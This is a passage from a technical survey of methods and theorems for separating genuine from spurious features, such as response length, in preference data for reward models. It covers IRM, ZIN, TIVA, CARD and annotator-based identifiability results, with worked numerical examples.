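| length | 8,500 pairs in which the longer response won | 1,500 pairs in which the shorter one won | The more correct response wins 75% of pairs in both groups |
| correctness | 7,500 pairs in which the more correct response won | 2,500 pairs in which the less correct one won | The longer response wins 85% of pairs in both groups |

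Grouping examples by whether a yes-or-no feature agrees with the label produces a gap of 1 for any such feature that sometimes disagrees with the label, so the size of the gap is not evidence that the feature is spurious. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal grouping requires knowing in advance either the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it.

EIIL usually takes an ordinarily trained model as its reference, and such a model tends to rely on the strongest predictor. It therefore works well when that predictor is spurious, but in its developers' tests on coloured digits it failed when the reference model learned the genuine feature instead. In the invented example it would treat length as spurious, which is right under Account A and wrong under Account B.

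Models may learn some genuine features as early as spurious ones, so the order of learning does not identify which are spurious. On photographs of birds, Creager and colleagues got better results from reference models that they had not fully trained, and they suspect that models learn easy features such as background colour first. Length is easier to compute than correctness, but so is whether a response is in the language of the question, and few developers would want a reward model to ignore that.

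Lin and colleagues examined a more ambitious method, which searches over divisions and penalises any feature that looks unstable under one of them. This can identify the genuine features only if they look stable under every division the search can reach. Corollary 1 shows that they do not if the division can depend on the label, on the inputs and label together, or on the identity of each example. In Account A, for example, a division could put the pairs in which the annotator chose the first response in one group and the rest in the other. The choice is then the same throughout each group, whichever response is more correct. Given which response is more correct, also knowing the group reduces the uncertainty about the choice from 0.81 bits to zero. Correctness therefore looks unstable, and the search penalises it along with length.

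Lin and colleagues count EIIL as an instance of this failure because it assigns each example to a group individually. EIIL avoids rejecting every feature by fixing the division once, using a single reference model, but its result then depends on which model is chosen.

The problem remains when the pairs are divided without using the labels. Suppose one group contains the pairs in which the more correct response is also the longer one, and the other group contains the rest. The more correct response is preferred in 94.4% of pairs in the first group and 34.6% in the second. Under Account A, correctness affects quality and length does not, yet correctness looks highly unstable because length carries extra information about the hidden quality.

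### When both features predict equally well

Assuming that the strongest predictor is spurious at least gives an answer in these examples. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case where it gives none. The data are graphs, which are networks of nodes and links such as molecules, and each graph joins a genuine piece to a spurious one. Two numbers describe an environment, namely how often the genuine piece disagrees with the label and how often the spurious piece does.

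In the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the first number is how often the genuine piece disagrees with the label, and the second is how often the spurious piece does. If the environments are recorded, the genuine piece is easy to find because its number does not change. Mixed in equal parts, they become (0.2, 0.2). Both pieces then agree with the label in 64% of graphs, only the genuine piece in 16%, only the spurious piece in 16%, and neither in 4%. Swapping the two pieces does not change these figures. The environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), in which the roles are reversed, produce the same mixture, so any algorithm given only the mixture must fail on one of the two datasets.

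Some methods create new environments instead of inferring them, by cutting graphs into an estimated genuine piece and an estimated spurious piece and recombining them. Chen and colleagues show how a wrong estimate makes the problem worse. In their example, each environment is a pair of numbers, the rates at which the genuine piece and the spurious piece disagree with the label. Environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) mix into (0.25, 0.15). If the algorithm mistakes the spurious piece for the genuine one, it keeps that piece with its label and attaches genuine pieces at random. In the new environment, (0.5, 0.15), the genuine piece agrees with the label only half the time, while the spurious piece still agrees 85% of the time.

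To exclude the tie, Chen and colleagues assume that the genuine and spurious pieces never have equally strong links with the label in any training environment. They say that this also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but both processes in that counterexample satisfy the assumption. Where X₁ is genuine, it disagrees with the label in 25% of examples in each environment, and X₂ disagrees in 20% and 10%. Where X₂ is genuine, it disagrees in 15%, and X₁ disagrees in 20% and 30%. X₂ therefore has the stronger link in every environment of both processes, and the mixed data are still identical. To tell the processes apart, the assumption would have to specify whether the genuine or the spurious link is stronger.

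The proof for their own method adds a condition on how the data divide into two subsets, and whether a division meets it depends on which feature is spurious. In their synthetic experiments, they also chose settings using validation data in which the spurious correlation was weaker than in training. Those validation data provide useful information that the mixed training data do not contain.

According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier graph method called CIGA works when the genuine piece of the graph has the stronger correlation with the label, and another called DisC is designed for the opposite case. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) also notes that CIGA and the methods that infer or augment environments each depend on an assumption about the strength of these correlations, and that the environment-based methods can fail when their assumption is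 wrong.

Recording the environments is not always enough either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, in a model with normally distributed features, the genuine part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the spurious features behave the same way in every environment.

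## Theorems on how much environments, auxiliary variables and group labels add

Recorded environments resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues because they split the mixed table in two, and the split depends on whether X₁ or X₂ is genuine.

| | X₁ genuine, environment 1 | X₁ genuine, environment 2 | X₂ genuine, environment 1 | X₂ genuine, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the spurious feature agrees with the label | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
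| Both features agree | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only X₁ agrees | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Only X₂ agrees | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither agrees | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method from 2019, exploits the difference by looking for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. For any set of features, one can fit a shared classifier to all the data and a separate classifier to each environment, then measure how much the separate classifiers reduce the loss. This reduction serves as a penalty, which is zero for a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

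With unlimited data, the lowest achievable loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | features), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. In the mixed data, this loss is 0.811 bits with X₁, 0.610 with X₂ and 0.511 with both, so ordinary training uses both. If X₁ is genuine, separate classifiers lower the loss on X₂ to 0.595 and leave the loss on X₁ unchanged. The penalty on X₂ is only about 0.014 bits, so it needs a large weight. The next table gives the loss plus 30 times the penalty.

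| Features used | If X₁ is genuine | If X₂ is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 0.811 | 1.101 |
| X₂ only | 1.041 | 0.610 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.680 |

The genuine feature alone has the lowest total under each process. With a weight below about 24, a model would still use both features when X₁ is genuine.

Lin and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its colour as X₂. The label followed shape in one dataset and colour in the other, and the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of test images. IRM with the recorded partition scored 66.4% on the first dataset and 84.7% on the second, close to the 72.1% and 85.0% of models that used only the genuine feature. EIIL, which infers the environments, scored 67.2% and 17.8%.

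### Auxiliary variables in place of a partition

If nobody recorded the environments, ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, relies on an auxiliary variable Z, such as a date or a location. A function ρ looks only at Z and gives each example a share in each of K environments. Training then solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

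Here Φ selects the features, ω is the shared classifier, and ω_k is the separate classifier for environment k. R is the average loss over all examples, R with the subscript ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the loss with each example weighted by its share in environment k, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The maximisation searches for the division into environments that makes the selected features look least stable, and the minimisation selects features that stay stable under that division.

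This is the search that rejects genuine features when the division can depend on the labels. Restricting the division to Z prevents that, provided Z meets two conditions. Z must tell nothing more about the label once the genuine features X_v are known, however ρ divides the data:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

Z must also expose every spurious feature. For each one, written X_s^k, some division must make its relation to the label differ between environments by at least a fixed amount C:

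$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

Suppose the data are preference pairs, correctness is genuine, length is spurious, and Z is the month in which a pair was collected. If the longer response wins 80% of pairs in spring and 90% in autumn, the month adds information about the winner beyond what length provides. If the more correct response wins 75% of pairs all year, the month adds no information once correctness is known. When both conditions hold, ZIN can separate the two features.

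Suppose the developer rewrites the annotators' instructions in June, and the more correct response wins 70% of pairs before the change and 80% after it. Dividing the data at June makes correctness look unstable, so ZIN drops this genuine feature if λ is large enough. Lin and colleagues prove this failure in their Proposition 1. Their Proposition 2 covers the opposite failure. If the response with headings wins 65% of pairs in every month, no division by month makes headings look unstable. Headings then improve prediction without incurring a penalty, so ZIN keeps this spurious feature.

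The proof that the conditions are sufficient compares the genuine features with every other selection. Any selection that includes a spurious feature incurs a penalty, and λ can be set large enough that this penalty exceeds the loss of a model that guesses. Any selection that leaves out a genuine feature predicts worse by some minimum amount. But λ must not be too large, because a real classifier only approximates the best one and λ also multiplies that classifier's errors. The permitted range for λ depends on constants such as C, which a developer who does not know the spurious features cannot calculate.

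The proof also assumes that a spurious feature's penalty does not vanish when other features are added. This fails if the genuine features determine the label completely, because the spurious feature then has nothing left to predict. Lin and colleagues think this is rare because most labels contain some noise, and preference labels do.

The two conditions are necessary for ZIN, but not necessarily for other methods. ZIN's guarantee covers features that are already separate or that a linear map has mixed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they have no proof for general nonlinear feature extractors. Reward models take raw text as input, so the guarantee does not cover them.

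Lin and colleagues recommend choosing a Z that neither causes the label nor results from it, and that is connected to the label, if at all, only through the genuine features. Nobody can check this against the data without already knowing the genuine features, so choosing Z relies on causal knowledge from outside the data.

They tested the effect of choosing the wrong Z on simulated examples scattered over a map. The genuine feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, so the best achievable accuracy was 80%. The strength of the spurious correlation varied only along the map's second coordinate. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3% with both coordinates as Z and 77.2% with the second alone. It fell to 16.8% with only the first coordinate, along which the spurious correlation does not vary. Using the inputs themselves as Z, which leaks information about the label, gave 26.0%.

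### Results on photographs, houses and satellite data

To test ZIN on real images, Lin and colleagues built a dataset from CelebA in which most of the women smile and most of the men do not. The task is to tell whether a person is smiling. ZIN did not receive the gender annotations. Its auxiliary variables came from seven other CelebA attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

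| Method | Extra information | Worst-case test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 47.6% |
| ZIN | one attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN | four attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN | seven attributes | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | true partition, from gender | 58.1% |
| IRM | true partition, from gender | 75.0% |

One attribute gave no improvement, and seven recovered roughly 70% of the gap between ordinary training and IRM with the true partition. The result for group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, shows that a correct partition doesn't guarantee a good result.

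Some of these attributes, such as blond hair, are closely tied to gender in CelebA, so they are a natural choice for someone who already suspects gender. Others may leak information about the label, smiling, since a smile lifts the cheeks. Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between gender and smiling differed between the environments ZIN inferred, which supports the claim that the attributes expose gender. They report no comparable check for leakage.

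Leakage did seem to matter on satellite data, where the task is to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower ZIN score to the climate variables containing information about the label.

A partition that looks sensible may still divide the data in the wrong places. In a third test, on house prices, IRM used a hand-made partition into five ten-year periods of construction. Its worst-case squared error was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.48 for ZIN with the year of construction as Z.

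### Finding an auxiliary variable inside the input

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes TIVA, a method meant to need neither a partition nor an auxiliary variable. It searches the input for parts that are statistically independent of the label and uses these in place of Z.

They argue that a part of the input that is independent of the label cannot be an effect of the label, because under faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation, an effect always depends statistically on its cause. In any causal graph, a variable that is not an effect of the label adds no information about it once the label's direct causes are known. The independent part of the input therefore leaks nothing, and a developer can establish this without knowing the direct causes.

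Something independent of the label can expose a spurious feature. Suppose half of all responses are good, and they come equally from two websites, one of which prints a greeting at the top and has a wordy house style.

| | Share of good responses that are long | Share of bad responses that are long |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy site, with greeting | 90% | 50% |
| Terse site, no greeting | 50% | 10% |

The greeting doesn't predict quality, because half of the responses on each site are good. But a long response is good 64% of the time if it has a greeting and 83% if it has none. Length therefore looks unstable when the data is split by greeting, and TIVA rejects it.

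The example also shows how TIVA avoids the impossibility theorem. In the rival account, length causes quality. If so, the wordy site should have more good responses, because it has more long ones (70% compared with 30%), but it does not. The rival account can hold only if the house style also lowers quality by exactly as much as length raises it, and faithfulness rules this out.

So TIVA replaces the partition with two assumptions, that no effects cancel and that the input contains something independent of the label that exposes every spurious feature. Tan and colleagues stress that independence from the label is easy to check, but checking that every spurious feature has been exposed requires knowing what they all are. TIVA would treat a spurious feature that behaves identically on both websites as genuine. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that independence patterns do not always determine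 the direction of causation, so a feature that TIVA accepts could be an effect of the label.

On the CelebA task, one version of TIVA reached a worst-case accuracy of 60.3% and another only 45.7%, below ordinary training. On the satellite data both reached 68.3%, better than ZIN. In simulations where the genuine feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the result depended heavily on how much the environments differed. When the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, the better version's worst-case accuracy was 74.6%. Raising the 70% to 90%, which made the environments more alike, lowered it to 34.8%. IRM, which was given the true partition, also declined, from 75.7% to 65.3%.

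### How different the environments must be

Zhou and colleagues measure the difference between environments with a separation parameter, γ. Their model has d features, of which k dimensions are genuine, and |E| environments with n examples each. The label is a weighted sum of the genuine features plus noise. The spurious features follow the label:

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \text{noise}$$

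Each entry of the vector μ⁽ᵉ⁾ measures how strongly one spurious feature follows the label in environment e. In this model, γ is the largest difference in any entry between two environments. For example, if a one-point rise in quality goes with 0.2 extra units of length on one website and 0.7 on another, and no other feature has a larger difference, then γ = 0.5.

When all the μ⁽ᵉ⁾ are equal, γ is 0 and every selection of features looks equally stable, so even unlimited data do not identify the genuine selection.

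When γ is positive and the environments differ in enough directions, there is a threshold for the number of examples per environment:

$$n^* = C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|E|\,\gamma^2}$$

The product k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify k genuine dimensions among d. C₀ is a constant that depends on the noise and on correlations between features, and Zhou and colleagues do not give its value. If n is less than half of n*, every method has a large error on some dataset of this kind. If n is more than twice n*, a method exists whose squared error shrinks in proportion to k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²).

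Because C₀ is unknown, the formula is useful mainly for comparisons. Suppose a developer has measured ten properties of each response, four of them genuine, so that k(d − k) = 24. The responses come from eight sources with γ = 0.5, and the developer estimates from a pilot study that the threshold is 600 examples per source, which gives C₀ = 50.

| Sources | γ | Threshold per source | Threshold in total |
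|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 600 | 4,800 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 300 | 4,800 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2,400 | 19,200 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 150 | 1,200 |

Doubling the number of sources leaves the total unchanged, but halving γ quadruples it. A developer choosing where to collect data therefore gains more from sources that differ sharply than from additional similar ones.

The number of environments also matters because γ measures only the largest gap. It could be 0.5 because of length while flattery follows quality equally in every environment and goes undetected. The threshold therefore applies only if every combination of spurious features varies between environments, which takes at least seven environments for six spurious features. A comparable theorem by Lin and colleagues for linear mixtures would require nine here. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure, and two were enough in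 the counterexample, which had one spurious feature.

Zhou and colleagues' simulations are consistent with the emphasis on diversity. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%, while raising n from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. On coloured digits with 2,000 examples, IRM's accuracy on the worst group was 61% at γ = 0 and 84% at γ = 0.8. IRM beat ordinary training by 7 points even at γ = 0. The theory doesn't explain this, but it concerns linear models rather than neural networks.

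The theorems suggest a check before training, in which a developer computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and takes the difference between the highest and the lowest. Small differences for every feature suggest spending the money on more varied sources. Length is easy to check this way, since every response has a word count.

### When recovery is possible but too slow

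Even with enough varied data, a learner may not find the genuine features in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few features among many, and a single spurious feature correlates more strongly with the label in one environment than in another. Comparing the environments easily exposes the spurious feature, but the hidden combination is hard to find because very many other combinations are just as stable across environments and don't predict the label.

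Searching through every candidate set of features succeeds with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the time it takes grows exponentially. Choosing 4 features out of 20 means checking 4,845 sets, while choosing 10 out of 200 means checking about 22 quadrillion. Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast algorithm for these datasets would also solve a certain sparse-recovery problem, which they assume no fast algorithm can solve.

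The whole result depends on that assumption, which resembles a widely used conjecture about finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a random network. Zhou and colleagues say that their assumption does not follow from existing results about that problem. They also describe the datasets as worst cases rather than typical ones. The construction works with only two environments, so collecting data from more sources would not necessarily help.

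In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them genuine, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Fast methods do well when the data have helpful structure, for example when each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments and each genuine feature's does not.

### What a group label adds

With group labels, a person has already identified the unstable feature, which a learner given only environments has to work out. In the counterexample, labels for X₂ divide the data into four groups, one for each combination of X₂ and Y. A developer can give these groups equal total weight, so that an example in which X₂ disagrees with Y counts 5.7 times as much as one in which they agree. X₂ then no longer helps predict Y, while X₁ still agrees with Y in 75% of the reweighted data. The model therefore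 learns to use X₁ alone, without any environments.

The procedure works the same way if somebody names X₁ as spurious, and the model then uses X₂ alone. Nobody could tell from the reweighted data that the choice was wrong. A group label therefore records what the developer intends the score to depend on, and can do so even if annotators really do choose responses for their length.

Lin and colleagues note that annotating groups can be expensive. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label make 2,048 groups, many of which would be empty in a typical dataset.

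### Naming recovered factors with few labels

Fewer labels are needed if an algorithm has already separated the underlying factors and people only have to name them. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) calculate how many labeled examples it takes to match each factor to a named concept.

People first supply the value of every named concept for n examples. For each concept, the method fits a regression on all the recovered factors, with a penalty that pushes the weights of most factors to zero. It then finds the one-to-one matching of concepts to factors that has the greatest total weight. In the linear case, a sufficient number of labels is

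$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\left(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}$$

Here d is the number of factors, δ is the permitted chance of a wrong matching, σ is the noise in the labels, and p is the number of terms that describe each factor's transformation. E is the accuracy the regression must reach, which for a correct matching is half the size of the true weight. The constant c grows as the factors become more correlated.

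The formula depends on the number of factors only through a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bracket equals 49.9 for 10 factors and 89.1 for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in factors less than doubles the number of labels required. But the total can still be large. If the noise is a tenth of the true weight and c is 4.4, the formula requires about 2,500 labeled examples to match ten factors.

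The guarantee also requires the factors to be nearly uncorrelated. With p = 1, no two factors may have a correlation above 1/14, about 0.07. Spurious features are a problem because they are correlated with genuine ones. In the invented preference pairs, the more correct response is also the longer one in 67.5% of cases, and the correlation between correctness and length is 0.35, far above the theorem's limit.

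In experiments, Fokkema and colleagues needed fewer labels than the formula suggests, and their method worked with correlations well above the limit. On simulated time series with ten factors, the linear version made no matching errors with 20 labeled examples when a well-suited algorithm had recovered the factors. With factors from a less suitable algorithm, it mismatched 41% of concepts at 20 examples, 20% at 100 and 2% at 1,000. At 10,000 examples it made no errors, but these factors still explained only 28% of the variation in the concepts, compared with 77% for those from the well-suited algorithm.

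## Theorems for preference data with several annotators or a named proxy

Two kinds of side information are particularly suited to preference data. A developer who already suspects that length is a spurious feature can count the words in every response, and some datasets record which annotator made each choice. Ng and colleagues prove a theorem for each kind. The first theorem needs a proxy S, a recorded variable that stands for the suspected spurious feature. The second needs no proxy, but needs several annotators who care about different things.

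### A proxy for the spurious feature

The first theorem assumes that latent factors Z generate the text, which consists of a prompt and its response, through an unknown one-to-one function. The factors may influence one another. Z_S contains the factors that depend statistically on S, and Z_C, which the paper calls bias-free, contains those independent of S. For example, a developer might flip a coin to choose between instructing a model to write a short answer and a long one, and record the instruction as S. Z_S then includes length, and Z_C might include accuracy and politeness.

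The theorem recovers Z_C as a block, meaning that the learned numbers together carry exactly the information in Z_C, but each may mix accuracy with politeness. This is enough for a reward model, which can learn to undo the mixing during training.

The main assumption, A1, is that the proxy affects every event that involves the spurious factors. For any set A of factor values that has positive probability, and in which membership depends on Z_S, there must be two values of the proxy with

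$$P(Z \in A \mid S=S_1) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S=S_2)$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learned model reproduces the data and its bias-free block is independent of S. Any event defined by that block then has the same probability for every value of S. But if the block depended on length, some such event would also depend on length, and by A1 its probability would change with S. The block is therefore a function of Z_C alone, and it keeps all the information in Z_C because the whole model is invertible.

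Ng and colleagues say that two values of S are enough, whereas the theorem they build on needs 2n + 1 values for n spurious factors. But A1 is a very strong assumption. Suppose length is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 under the short instruction and mean 1 under the long one. Then 34% of responses have a length between 0 and 1 under either instruction. This event depends on length, but its probability doesn't depend on the proxy, so A1 fails.

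*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023), which makes a similar assumption, argues that such coincidences are very unlikely when there are many domains and they differ enough. A third instruction with an average length of 2 would remove this coincidence, but others remain however many instructions there are. Suppose accuracy and politeness are independent standard normal factors at every length. A rival account can rotate the two by an angle that grows with length, so that its first factor is accuracy for short responses and politeness for long ones. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every length, so it is independent of S, and the rival account fits the data perfectly. A reward model that receives only the rotated pair cannot distinguish accuracy from politeness.

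A1 rules out this rival only by ruling out the case that produces it, in which continuous genuine factors are independent of the spurious ones. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) contains a related result, that invariant factors are not identifiable in general when an assumption of this type fails.

### What independence from the proxy removes

"Bias-free" here means independent of S, so the choice of S determines what the reward model loses. If S is the measured word count instead of a randomly assigned instruction, everything correlated with word count belongs to Z_S. In the invented preference pairs, that would include correctness, and the reward model would have nothing left to learn from. Assigning the instruction at random helps only if the instruction doesn't affect correctness, and a strict word limit probably does.

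The loss could be large in real data. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging the quality of legal work, estimates that about 66% of the preference advantage above chance is associated with length. The paper cautions that this need not be a bias, since good legal work is often longer because it covers edge cases and details. A reward model with no access to length or anything correlated with it could lose much of that signal, genuine or not.

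### Experiments with a named proxy

To apply the first theorem, Ng and colleagues built a method called CARD. It trains a variational autoencoder that splits its representation of each text into a bias-free part and a spurious part, and it penalizes any dependence between the bias-free part and S. It then trains an ordinary reward model on the bias-free part alone.

On simulated data with a two-valued proxy and 20,000 examples per value, the true and the learned bias-free factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Recovery was good even though A1 cannot hold exactly with only two proxy values, which may be partly due to the autoencoder's inductive bias.

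Two tests used text. In the first, each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the correct responses where the user was right, and to 20% of the wrong responses where the user was wrong. They weakened or reversed this pattern in the test data. The second test used shoe reviews, and the preferred response was the correct label, positive or negative. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The test data ranged from the same pattern to its complete reversal.

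| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy, agreement phrase | Worst-case accuracy, colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM, which penalises dependence on the named feature | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD did best in both tests, but a further comparison on the shoe reviews suggests that dropping the spurious part explains only some of the gain. A reward model trained on both parts of the autoencoder's representation reached an accuracy of 0.55, against 0.31 for the ordinary model. Dropping the spurious part added another 0.05, but it also cut a measure of reliance on the concepts from 0.42 to 0.15. A model trained on the spurious part alone reached 0.53. That part probably contained some information about sentiment too, because a model that had only colour and size to go on should have done far worse than chance when the pattern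 reversed.

The first test also departs from the theorem. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a training response with the phrase is correct 80% of the time and one without it 40% of the time. Correctness therefore depends on the proxy and belongs to Z_S by the paper's definition. CARD may have kept some information about correctness because its penalty only discourages dependence on S.

### What disagreement between annotators can reveal

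Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a known proxy. Their second theorem, which drops the proxy, has no experiments behind it. It assumes that annotator k gives each response a score

$$R_k = w_k \cdot Z + \text{noise}$$

where w_k is a list of weights, one for each factor, and a weight of zero means that the annotator ignores the factor. The theorem identifies, again as a block, the factors that every annotator uses.

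In the paper's example, the first annotator uses Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and Z₄, and the second uses Z₃, Z₄ and Z₅, so they share Z₃ and Z₄. Suppose Z₁ is formatting, Z₂ flattery, Z₃ correctness, Z₄ clarity and Z₅ a confident tone. Then the first annotator likes formatting and flattery and the second likes a confident tone, but both want correct and clear answers.

The proof first shows that matching every annotator's scores determines the factors up to a linear mixing, then uses sparsity to rule out the harmful mixtures. Suppose some annotators care only about correctness. Their scores depend on one factor in the true account, but on two in an account that rotates correctness and length by 45 degrees. Choosing the account that gives each annotator as few factors as possible therefore avoids the rotation. The estimator in the proof takes as input how many factors each annotator uses and how many they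 all share, which a developer would not know.

The theorem makes four assumptions. A2 is a technical condition on the noise, which normal noise satisfies. A3 requires the responses to vary in every factor. A4 requires at least as many linearly independent lists of weights as there are factors. The example has five factors but only two annotators, so it does not meet A4. It shows which factors are shared, but nobody could recover them from those two annotators alone.

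A5 requires the weights to vary freely among annotators who use the same factors. In the following invented example, every annotator uses correctness, and a rival account replaces length with D, which is correctness plus twice length.

| | True weights (correctness, length) | Rival weights (correctness, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

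Both accounts give every response the same three scores. The rival has four nonzero weights and the true account has five, so a search for the sparsest account favours the rival. In the rival, no factor is common to all three annotators. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because D can always be defined to match one of them exactly. A5 rules this out by assuming that no exact ratio of weights has a positive probability, which can be true of an unlimited population but never of a finite pool. A practical method would have to treat a factor as shared if nearly everyone uses it, which the theorem does not cover.

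The theorem also assumes that annotators give numerical scores, whereas preference data record only choices. Extending it to choices seems possible, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the probability that an annotator chooses one response over another determines the difference between the two responses' scores. But the extension would need enough choices from each annotator to estimate that person's weights separately. MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets that identify annotators, has 30,847 choices from 227 people once ties are removed, an average of about 136 each.

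### Two conditions on the annotators

The theorem recovers shared factors, and a corollary shows that these are the genuine ones when every annotator uses all the genuine factors and no spurious factor is common to all annotators. Ng and colleagues describe both conditions as necessary.

Adding a length bias to both annotators in the paper's example breaks the second condition. If length is Z₆, the first annotator uses Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, Z₄ and Z₆, and the second uses Z₃, Z₄, Z₅ and Z₆. They share correctness, clarity and length, so the method treats all three as genuine. If the second annotator ignores clarity, the first condition fails, because the method discards clarity along with formatting and flattery.

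Enlarging the pool makes one condition more likely to hold and the other less likely. Suppose length influences each annotator with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it influences both members of a pair is 90%, but the chance that it influences all 227 people in a pool the size of MultiPref's is about 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that each annotator independently overlooks clarity with probability 1%. Two annotators both use it 98% of the time, but all 227 use it only 10% of the time. A small pool therefore tends to keep spurious factors, but enlarging it to remove them tends to discard genuine ones.

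The first condition looks doubtful for real annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists cases where people judge a response with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever dimension is most salient, or rely on superficial features under time pressure. An annotator who attends to correctness on one prompt and tone on the next has no fixed list of weights. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that annotators have stable individual biases, which the theorem needs, but also cites a study in which they answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. The theorem allows for this inconsistency if it is random noise, but not if the weights change from one response to another.

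The second condition is also hard to guarantee. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, attributes many effects of length and formatting to general tendencies in human judgment, and says they are hard to eliminate during data collection. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, which still matters because the theorem counts any nonzero weight. However, an average over many people can hide some who ignore length, and one such person is enough to make length spurious under the corollary.

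### Biases that every annotator shares

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies shared biases for attributes that the developer names in advance. In its model, a response has a genuine reward, and annotator k adds a personal bias θ_k if the response has the attribute, such as being long. The paper proves that the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but not the average bias, provided that chains of common comparisons link all the annotators.

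For example, suppose that length has no genuine value and three annotators favour long responses by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points. Every vote would be equally probable if length were worth 1 point and the annotators' biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5, because each annotator gives length the same total weight in both cases. The votes therefore do not determine how much of that weight is bias.

Ng and colleagues resolve this by assumption. If three annotators give length weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, their corollary classes it as genuine because all three use it. If the weights are 0, 0.5 and 1.0, it classes length as spurious, although the annotators differ by the same amounts. Ferrara and colleagues leave the split to the developer and call it "a normative decision".

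Their method, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), estimates the annotators' biases while training the chatbot. By default it keeps the attribute as common as it was in the starting model, but a developer can set a different target. The researchers tested it on responses signed with names that suggest a gender and a race, using simulated annotators with known biases. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from about one half to 0.96, and the new method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in length that DPO caused. But a low rate of long answers is evidence of success only if the starting model's rate was right.

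### CausalRM and its missing environments

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which needs neither a named proxy nor several annotators. The method splits a language model's internal representation of a response into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. The score depends only on the causal part. A second predictor predicts the preference from the non-causal part, and training alters the representation to make that prediction fail. Other loss terms limit the information in each part and require the two together to reconstruct the original representation.

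The paper's identifiability theorem concerns data from several environments, which affect only the spurious factors. It assumes the following:

- The environments satisfy a variability assumption of the same form as A1, with environments in place of proxy values.
- The learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment.
- The true causal factors are the smallest set of information sufficient to predict the reward, and the learned part is sufficient too.

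The first two assumptions imply that the learned part cannot depend on the spurious factors, by the same contradiction as in Ng and colleagues' proof. The third ensures that the learned part keeps all the relevant information.

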